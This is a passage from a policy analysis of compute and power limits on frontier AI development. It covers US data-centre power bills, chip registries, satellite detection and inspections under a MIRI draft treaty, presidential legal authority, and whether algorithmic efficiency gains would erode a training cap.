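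Hale (2026) reports in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* that the US House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September. Two weeks later, the Senate voted 57–43 in favour, but the bill needed 60 votes and failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans*, its opponents, mostly Democrats, called it "toothless" because it told state regulators to consider making large users pay but did not require them to.

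After the election, the Senate passed a second bill that went further, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 votes to 33. It now needs the approval of the House. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* describes how the bill would have the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, set financial protections for data centres above 20 megawatts. The owners would pay more of the cost of the infrastructure they need.

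The same bill would speed up approvals for power plants and transmission lines. In The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*, the environmentalist Bill McKibben objected that it would be "highly ironic" if Congress made data centres easier to build in response to an election shaped by opposition to them. New power plants are good news for households worried about their electricity bills but bad news for people who want to slow AI, because they remove one of the few things already slowing it.

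Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants a stricter version in the next Congress. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Landsman's existing bill, H.R. 8033, would make certain utilities charge data centres above 50 megawatts for all the power and equipment needed to serve them. FERC would approve the rates, and Landsman said it could fine companies up to $15 million a day if they did not cover their costs.

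Even the strict version would barely restrain a frontier developer, because electricity is a small part of what AI costs. At the price Scher and colleagues give, the H100s for a 1-gigawatt site would cost about $22 billion. If the site ran all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $700 million. One Oregon utility raised data centres' bills by 30%, according to Tom's Hardware. The same increase would add $210 million a year, or about 1% of the price of the chips, and a developer that expects a better model to earn billions would pay it.

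### Power limits as a safety tool

A power limit would still have advantages for someone mainly concerned about dangerous AI. A developer must apply for permits and a grid connection long before switching on a large data centre, so a regulator would learn of its plans early. Large sites are also hard to hide. The utility measures power use independently, whereas a cap on the size of a training run depends on the developer's own count of operations, at least until inspectors check it.

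The regulators also already exist. Hochul's order took effect the day she signed it and needed no new agency or definition of a frontier model. Congress, by contrast, has spent months on AI safety bills without passing one.

A limit on electricity may also have more effect than a limit on other inputs. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School told Live Science that the world has enough energy, but that reliable capacity "at the right place and the right time" is scarce. If power is the input that developers find hardest to get, a year's delay in a grid connection could slow them more than a higher price for chips would. A limit on a site's power also covers everything that runs there, including the small experiments and AI agents that a cap on training runs misses.

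How much a construction freeze would slow AI depends on how fast developers plan to grow. If a company planned to double its computing power every year, a two-year freeze on building and upgrades would leave it with a quarter of what it had planned. But it could still use the computing power it had when the freeze began, and a 1-gigawatt site could complete almost nine training runs of 10^27 FLOP a year. *Data Centers and Energy Affordability in the 2026 State of the Union*, published by the clean-energy trade association BCSE, puts US data-centre capacity at 41 gigawatts. Most of it probably serves ordinary computing, but AI companies could outbid other users for the space. A freeze would also protect developers that had already built data centres from competition by those that hadn't.

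The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes restrictions on technology, argues for narrower tools in *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won't Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* (2026). It calls the federal and state moratoria a "sledgehammer" for problems that governments could solve cheaply in other ways. This is a strong objection to a moratorium meant to protect household bills, since a duty to pay does that more directly, but it doesn't address Sanders's concern about the future of humanity. The better objection on that point is that a construction pause blocks new data centres for hospitals and banks as well as for AI, while leaving the most advanced developers free to train on the computing capacity they already own.

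The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues on its *AI Regulation* page that AI regulation "goes hand in hand" with data-centre regulation, so that any data centres that do get built can't serve harmful technology. Combining the two is more persuasive than a power limit alone. A pause on construction could give legislators time to write safety rules, and those rules could cover the data centres that the pause leaves running.

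Developers can also build elsewhere. A pause in one state sends projects to another, and a model trained in Ohio is just as available and dangerous in New York. Export controls limit which chips can be sent to China, so President Trump overstates how easily projects could move there when he warns that China "will take any Data Center that we don't want". But a national pause without something like the export ban in S. 4214 would encourage companies to build in whichever friendly country offered the most electricity.

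Companies may find it easier to avoid limits on electricity use by leaving the grid than by moving abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that some of the largest companies are already moving data centres off-grid, which makes a refused connection much less of an obstacle. Concern about electricity bills is also pushing them off the grid. BCSE describes one federal proposal that would make existing data centres leave the grid within ten years, and legislation from Senators Tom Cotton and Chris Van Hollen that would require operators to find their own power. Those measures could protect other customers, but they would also take away a safety regulator's simplest tool, refusing a connection. A safety limit would therefore have to cover electricity that a company generates itself.

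A limit on electricity use would also have to add up a company's separate sites. New York's order applies to each data centre of 50 megawatts or more, and the size test in S. 4214 counts only buildings on the same or connected land. A developer could build twenty sites of 49 megawatts each, link them with fast fibre and have nearly a gigawatt. Training one model across many distant sites is slower and harder than training it in one place, but a company facing a strict limit would have good reason to learn how to do it.

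## Detecting violations and enforcing the limits

A regulator can enforce a compute limit only on developers whose chips it can find. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure nobody uses a monitored chip for something forbidden. These problems cover only detection, so someone must still decide that a developer broke the rule, stop the violation and punish it.

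Limits are easiest to enforce when a government applies its own law at home, because it can demand records, question employees and prosecute people who lie. IFP thinks this could work today without new technology. Two rival governments have no court above them and expect each other to cheat, so they need better evidence.

| Tool | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, and where they are | Chips sold or smuggled before it began | Sales records exist, but no international registry |
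| On-site inspection | Whether a building holds AI chips, and how many | Buildings nobody suspects | Possible now, if the inspectors can get in |
| Satellites | Large sites, from their cooling equipment and power lines | Most sites below about 10 megawatts | In use |
| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Whether the load is AI | Utilities already hold the data |
| Mechanisms built into chips | A chip's location and perhaps its type of work | Older chips, and owners able to tamper | Basic features exist; robust ones may take years |
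| Declarations checked against samples | Whether the chips did the work their owner declared | Chips nobody declared | Research stage |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Some national protections, but no international scheme |

### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a data centre, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for now, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips.

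Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It has matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips with no identified owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

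Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs as many cooling towers as a much bigger building normally would. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive appearance.

An automated classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four below that level. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that their figure of 10,000 H100s rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

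Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre's demand hardly changes between day and night, but neither does that of smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, so inspectors could visit them all, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter too. But there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use a similar amount of power.

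All of this assumes the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal.

Whistleblowers might expose a secret data centre that satellites miss, because such a site needs builders, cooling technicians, hardware suppliers and researchers, any of whom could report it. The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any contract that silenced them, and have member states offer asylum to them and their families. It doesn't offer whistleblowers money, partly because a government might see that as paying its citizens to betray it. These protections would help someone who can reach a foreign embassy more than someone who works under guard at a military base.

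### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once chips are in a monitored building, inspectors can reliably switch off the power as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider this problem solvable even if the compute limit is very low. But switching everything off would also stop hospitals and businesses from using AI, so researchers are looking for ways to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

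One of the simplest ways to enforce a limit on training is to slow the network between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips training a model together have to exchange much more data than chips answering users' requests. If inspectors connect the chips with slow cables, they can still run existing models but can't easily train a large one. This works only until somebody finds a good way to train over slow connections.

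Another method is to have the owner declare what the chips did, then repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 H100s secretly spends 1% of its time on a forbidden job. Over a month, at 40% of top speed, that is about 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit for post-training. If repeating an hour of one chip's work always exposed a false declaration, inspectors who repeated n randomly chosen hours would catch the owner with probability:

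1 − 0.99^n

With a sample of 300, the probability of detecting a violation is 95%, and the computing would cost $600 at $2 an hour. Making sure that the owner has declared every chip and hasn't altered the records would cost more, and inspectors would need trusted hardware on which to repeat the work.

Mechanisms built into chips could eventually reduce the need for inspectors. Some current chips have secure areas that could report the chip's location after a software update, but an owner can decline the update, and a government could probably defeat the protection. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they report little progress since then. They hope engineers could add such protection to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

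According to IFP, none of these verification technologies was mature in 2026, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people in the world were working on them. Most of the promising ideas had no working prototype. One obstacle is hardware, since a good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP proposes that the US government and AI companies build shared test clusters, followed by a pilot data centre that outsiders can fully verify. It also proposes a competition in which teams make mock agreements about their chips and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching other teams that cheat.

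These sums are small compared with what AI companies spend on chips, and the work would be useful for many kinds of agreement. Without it, IFP warns, governments that wanted an international agreement would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres, so an agreement meant to slow AI could end up stopping it.

### Inspections under the MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft combines nearly all these tools. It requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Under this rule, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a job together, or have connections between them that carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. There is a separate limit on their combined memory.

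Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared buildings and give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist. They would update the register at least every 90 days and ask permission 14 days before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, since someone might otherwise report chips as broken and repair them in secret.

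Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre would stay where it is, with inspectors and cameras added. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, those chips would have to stay off.

Scher and colleagues would start with the biggest clusters, because those could break the training cap soonest. The table shows their schedule alongside the time each cluster needs to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which makes these times shorter than with 16-bit arithmetic on the same chips.

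| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering it | Chance of spotting it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Good, unless hidden |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Fairly good, unless hidden |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Poor |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Very poor |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very poor |

For most cluster sizes, the target date falls just before a cluster that started on the first day could finish an illegal run, so there is almost no room for delay. For the sizes that satellites can't detect, the schedule relies on sales records and honest reporting. It also conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline, because Scher and colleagues don't expect to register the smallest clusters until the second year.

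A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, which may be enough to check specific tips but is far too few to search a large country for small clusters.

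The larger weakness is that a challenge inspection needs the Executive Council's unanimous consent, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The council must also agree before it can find that a member broke the treaty, demand that the member give up chips or call for sanctions. It therefore could not punish either country, though they are the two most able to build superintelligence.

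The draft partly addresses this problem. American and Chinese inspectors would already be at each other's declared sites, and each government would run its own verification programme using spies and satellites. The treaty body would have to share everything it learned with both governments. A government that found a secret site could act without the council's approval. Enforcement between the two main powers would therefore depend on what each was prepared to do to the other. A veto over inspections might still be worth having, because using it would itself be a warning.

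### Controls on research

Clusters get harder to find if researchers learn to do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. Satellites can probably detect a cluster of 10,000 chips, but at that rate, a job that needs that many today would need fewer than 1,000 in just over two years. The draft would therefore restrict research as well as hardware.

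The restrictions would cover research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. A division of the technical body would classify each kind of research as controlled, meaning governments must monitor it, or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

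Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce this because few people have the skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments would keep in touch with researchers in related fields. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, track changes in their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

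A large secret research programme might well leak. The draft is much less convincing about detecting a few people with an idea and ordinary computers, and its sponsors acknowledge that spies could miss such a group. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Watching all of them would take so much surveillance that many supporters of AI safety would oppose it, but a government that watched only the leading few thousand could miss the next important discovery.

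### Ways around the limits

Chips already in private hands are a problem for any registry. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy them or offer owners cheap electricity in a monitored building. Police could pose as buyers and sellers to catch smugglers. These measures should bring in most of the chips owned by companies and universities, which have little use for hardware they can't admit to owning. A government that bought smuggled chips for a secret project would have much less reason to declare them.

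A developer might also spread a training run over many small sites. Twenty-four clusters of 16 H100s could in principle reach 10^24 FLOP in a month. The chips would cost about $12 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. Under the draft, clusters working on one job would count as one, so this would be illegal, but none of the sites would look unusual from outside. Slow connections make such training inefficient today, so the draft would ban research into making it easier. A higher cap would be easier to enforce against this method, because at 10^27 FLOP the developer would need a thousand times as many chips to finish in the same time and would have trouble buying them unnoticed.

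Secret government projects worry negotiators more than secret private ones, because a state controls its own police, power company and airspace. Scher and colleagues think large secret AI sites probably don't exist yet. They want governments to start tracking chips before any treaty takes effect, because a state that expects a treaty could hide some of its chips beforehand. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep their chips and what they use them for, as the agencies already do with nuclear material.

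Inspectors could also see too much. A data centre may hold trade secrets, medical records or military plans, and governments don't want a rival's officials inside. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. Sensitive sites could rely more on automated monitoring and admit fewer foreigners.

IFP describes two technical approaches that would reveal less. Meters could identify the type of work from a few measurements, such as power draw, without any sensitive information leaving the building. A trusted AI system could read the secret material, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Each side would have to be confident that the other hadn't tampered with that system, and nobody has yet shown how to make that possible. Lighter checks at military sites would make an agreement easier to sign, but governments would also be most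 likely to hide forbidden projects there.

### Countries that refuse to join

The MIRI draft uses access to chips as its main incentive. Members could buy AI chips and run them under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be refused. Members would also need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips or the equipment to make them. A country with no chip industry would have a good reason to join, although one with a large stock of chips could hold out for years.

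If trade restrictions failed, members could turn to sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hackers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A government could take them if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It would have to publish its reasons, keep its action proportionate and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

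A country that had not joined would have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. They argue that self-defence may require acting early because the threat could develop quickly. Few governments would accept this argument from a rival preparing to bomb them.

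Whether the threat of force makes sense depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues think building it would be comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, and that a limited strike is the smaller risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could think bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre is far more dangerous than leaving it alone. The draft states the threat openly because a country that doesn't know what would provoke a strike might provoke one by mistake.

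Leaving the treaty would not exempt a country from its limits. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, left out of the draft, that would let the United States and China each permanently switch off the other's chips. That would make leaving pointless, but few generals would want a rival to be able to switch off their country's chips in a crisis.

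### What nuclear inspectors have caught

The closest precedent is the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Governments have accepted continuous foreign monitoring of valuable and sensitive sites for decades.

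The IAEA's record is much better at declared sites than at hidden ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors more access to look for undeclared material. Intelligence from other governments helped the agency uncover secret activity in North Korea and Iran. Inspectors would probably have taken longer on their own, which supports MIRI's decision to rely heavily on national spy agencies.

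Detecting a violation did not always lead to a remedy. The IAEA demanded a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium, and North Korea refused. It later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept its weapons despite UN sanctions. Iran accepted limits in 2015, but only after years of sanctions and a cyberattack that destroyed many of its centrifuges. Israel and the United States still bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

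The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally credited with keeping the number of nuclear states low. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, built nuclear weapons, as did North Korea. Four failures in more than fifty years is a good result by the usual standards of arms control, but a similar record with superintelligence would be a disaster by MIRI's standard, because Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence could kill everyone. They say that precedents show such arrangements are politically possible, not that they will work for AI.

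Inspectors would also have less time to detect violations of an AI treaty than of a nuclear one. Producing material for a bomb usually takes months or years, whereas a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run in days. One advantage for enforcing AI limits is that the supply of advanced chips depends on fewer companies than the supply of nuclear material does, so a government would find it harder to start from nothing.

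### Whether a US president could act alone

No treaty is in force, so the first binding cap might be national. AI Futures Project claims the US government could already require companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation". A reader of its post replied that no existing law mentions training runs or the allocation of compute, and that a president would have to stretch one of two statutes written for other purposes.

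The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put defence orders ahead of others and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. The reader points out that Congress designed it to make factories produce more, so using it to limit data centres would be new. This objection is serious for a training cap but weaker for a rule on how companies divide their compute, since any allocation takes something from one use to give it to another. A president could, for example, reserve chips for defending power grids against hackers, leaving companies with less for research. But the government would have to show that it needed the chips for defence, and an order meant mainly to slow AI research would invite a lawsuit.

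The Act more clearly supports requiring developers to provide information. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Act that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A future president could restore the reporting requirement, which would help detect violations but would not forbid anything.

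The other statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, it lets the government block dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. It might therefore support an order to stop a Chinese company from renting American chips. It would be much harder to apply to an American company training a model on its own chips, because the property may have no foreign owner and the danger would come from inside the country.

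The Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026 that the president's power to "regulate … importation" under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not include tariffs. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the majority agreed on one ground, that these words do not include a power to tax. The ruling does not settle whether a compute cap would be legal, because a cap is not a tax and IEEPA expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" some uses of property.

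Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which could matter more. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Roberts wrote that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes", as Reason (2026) reported. A cap that halted the most valuable projects of several of the world's richest companies would surely count as a major question, and neither statute mentions such a cap.

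But only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts on that point. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result from the ordinary meaning of the text, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). The reader who replied to AI Futures Project overstates the case by treating the doctrine as part of the Court's ruling. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine looks "more tenuous" after the decision. A president defending a compute cap would still face three justices likely to demand clear words from Congress, and would have to persuade most of the others that an old statute covered a new kind of limit.

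An order can have large effects before a court strikes it down. The government collected more than $200 billion in tariffs while they were in force. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An emergency compute cap might also survive for months, perhaps long enough to deal with a sudden danger. But a judge could suspend it within days, and companies that expected to win in court would keep their research ready to resume.

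The executive branch can also use export controls, which led Anthropic to halt access to two models in June 2026. Under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, so a developer with many foreign researchers may need licences for its ordinary work. But these rules govern who may receive a technology, so they don't limit how much compute an American company may use.

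A lasting cap would therefore need a new statute. In practice, a treaty would need one too, because the government would have to impose the treaty's limits on private companies. Congress passed a law in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A reader of AI Futures Project's post estimates that it would take four to six years to pass a law, set up an agency and write enforceable rules. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws in days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress usually acts that fast only after a disaster, so it would be safer to draft a bill beforehand.

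Even a statute might not support everything in the MIRI draft. A ban on publishing research would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. US law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy is constitutional. Limits on hardware would be easier to defend, since capping how many chips a company may run doesn't directly forbid speech.

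## Whether limiting compute limits capability

Even if every developer obeyed a cap on training compute, algorithmic progress could keep making models more capable. A simple formula describes the problem:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to the methods of a chosen date. Suppose a new training method needs 10^24 FLOP to match what today's methods achieve with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its efficiency relative to today is 3, so a training run that uses 10^24 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Better training data also raises efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, so "algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name for the whole effect.

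If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap C allows this much effective compute after t years:

C × g^t

If training efficiency triples every year, then after three years a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would match one that uses 27 times as much compute with today's methods, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold for extra duties. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the same run would match one that uses 216 times as much, or about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is also above California's threshold.

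### How fast efficiency grows

The usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 6.3.

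Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability, because any one test soon becomes too easy to show progress. It then estimates how much extra compute raises capability and attributes the rest of the improvement to efficiency. Its main estimate is that efficiency improves by a factor of 6 a year, but this ranges from 2 to 50 depending on which family of models is used to measure the effect of compute.

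MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures progress more directly, by tracking the least compute that anyone had used to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average factor of about 60. Overall, MIRI expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

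The rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and attributed it to two models whose developers had used a lot of compute inefficiently. Removing both models lowered the average to 44 times a year but left the median at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim about them. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because newer models are better prepared for the tests, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low.

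| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | A 10^24 FLOP run after three years is worth | Time until it matches a 10^26 FLOP run today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper led by Ho | 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI's newsletter, best guess | 10 times | 10^27 | 2 years |
| MIRI, overall expectation | 20 times | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 years |
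| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 years |

Epoch AI's newsletter guesses that AI methods become 2 to 50 times as efficient each year (an 80% range), but it also explains why even a factor of 10 is hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough for that. Better data may explain much of the gap, and so may methods that help large models more than small ones.

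The MIRI estimate is also narrower than the formula suggests, because it measures only how quickly developers become able to reproduce an existing capability with less compute. These developers know the capability is possible, may know how it was achieved, and can train on the first model's outputs. Going beyond the best existing model is probably slower. If existing models are safe enough to keep using, as MIRI assumes, capped developers do little harm by catching up with them. The danger begins when a legal training run can produce a better model, and no estimate in the table measures how quickly that would happen under a worldwide cap.

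*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability varies between developers by a factor of up to 61. If one company needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a capability and another needs 6 × 10^25, a cap between those amounts would keep only the second from reaching it. But the paper attributes most frontier progress to larger training runs, which a cap would stop.

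### Whether a cap would slow the search for better methods

The formula treats g as fixed, but researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might slow the growth of efficiency. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute they have needed in the past. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers published unusually full accounts of their methods. Barnett then found the paper that introduced each improvement and estimated the total compute used to train all the models in its experiments.

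The totals are often tiny. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design that most language models now use, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, or 1/25,000 of MIRI's cap. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed only a brief test. Some of these tests still required a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

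Barnett's list gives the following shares for different limits on the total compute behind each improvement.

| Limit on total experiments | Improvements still possible, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 (39%) |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 (50%) |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 (67%) |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 (81%) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 (100%) |

MIRI's cap would not have prevented any of the algorithmic improvements, and two-thirds stayed below 10^22 FLOP, so they would not have needed an inspector's approval. Barnett calculates that restricting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out about half of the improvements, as would restricting them to the compute that trained GPT-2. Barnett concludes that compute caps "alone are unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

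Some of the study's limitations make caps look less effective than they are. The original papers rarely report failed experiments, and Barnett didn't count later tests of whether an idea still helped in a large model. The compute used to develop a new improvement has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine improvements that needed almost none. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a limit at that level would start to matter. However, researchers with less compute would plan smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, which would reduce a cap's effect. Barnett also looked only at pre-training, while much recent progress has come from post-training.

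The count gives every improvement equal weight, although some matter far more than others. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the newer components they tested made the model less than 10 times as efficient, and they estimate that other improvements add less than another factor of 10. The 2024 paper had implied a 22,000-fold gain since 2012.

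Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard of text prediction and about a 29th to reach a higher one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. They attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured logarithmically) to the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more in larger runs.

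A cap would be more effective if most measured progress came from applying a few methods to ever larger runs, because much of that progress should stop when the runs stop growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that efficiency gains independent of scale amounted to a factor of only about 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 9% a year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run three years from now would only match a 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP run using today's methods.

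A regulator shouldn't rely on that figure. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to runs of 10^23 means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The figure also leaves out post-training and better data. And the methods may work best in large runs only because that is what developers wanted them for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that in an extreme case, where new methods help only if compute keeps growing, capability would eventually stagnate under a fixed limit. But it adds that a lasting limit might lead researchers to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

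### If total compute stops growing

Barnett's method shows whether an experiment would fit under a limit, but not how many experiments researchers need before one succeeds. A laboratory that can run a thousand experiments a month will probably find more improvements than one that can run ten, even if every experiment is small. This is why studies of total compute reach a more hopeful conclusion about limits.

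*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability with METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

Their argument has three steps. A model's horizon depends on its effective compute. Efficiency improves through experiments, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, so steady growth in efficiency requires steady growth in experimental compute. Finally, both the horizon and the compute used for research and training grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If all this is right, the two growth rates must be proportional:

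growth rate of time horizon = k × growth rate of compute

where k is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every 14 months instead.

They tested one part of the theory on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families in which models of different sizes use the same methods. As the theory predicts, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the horizon by a similar amount, about 2.8. But they had only two families to test, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

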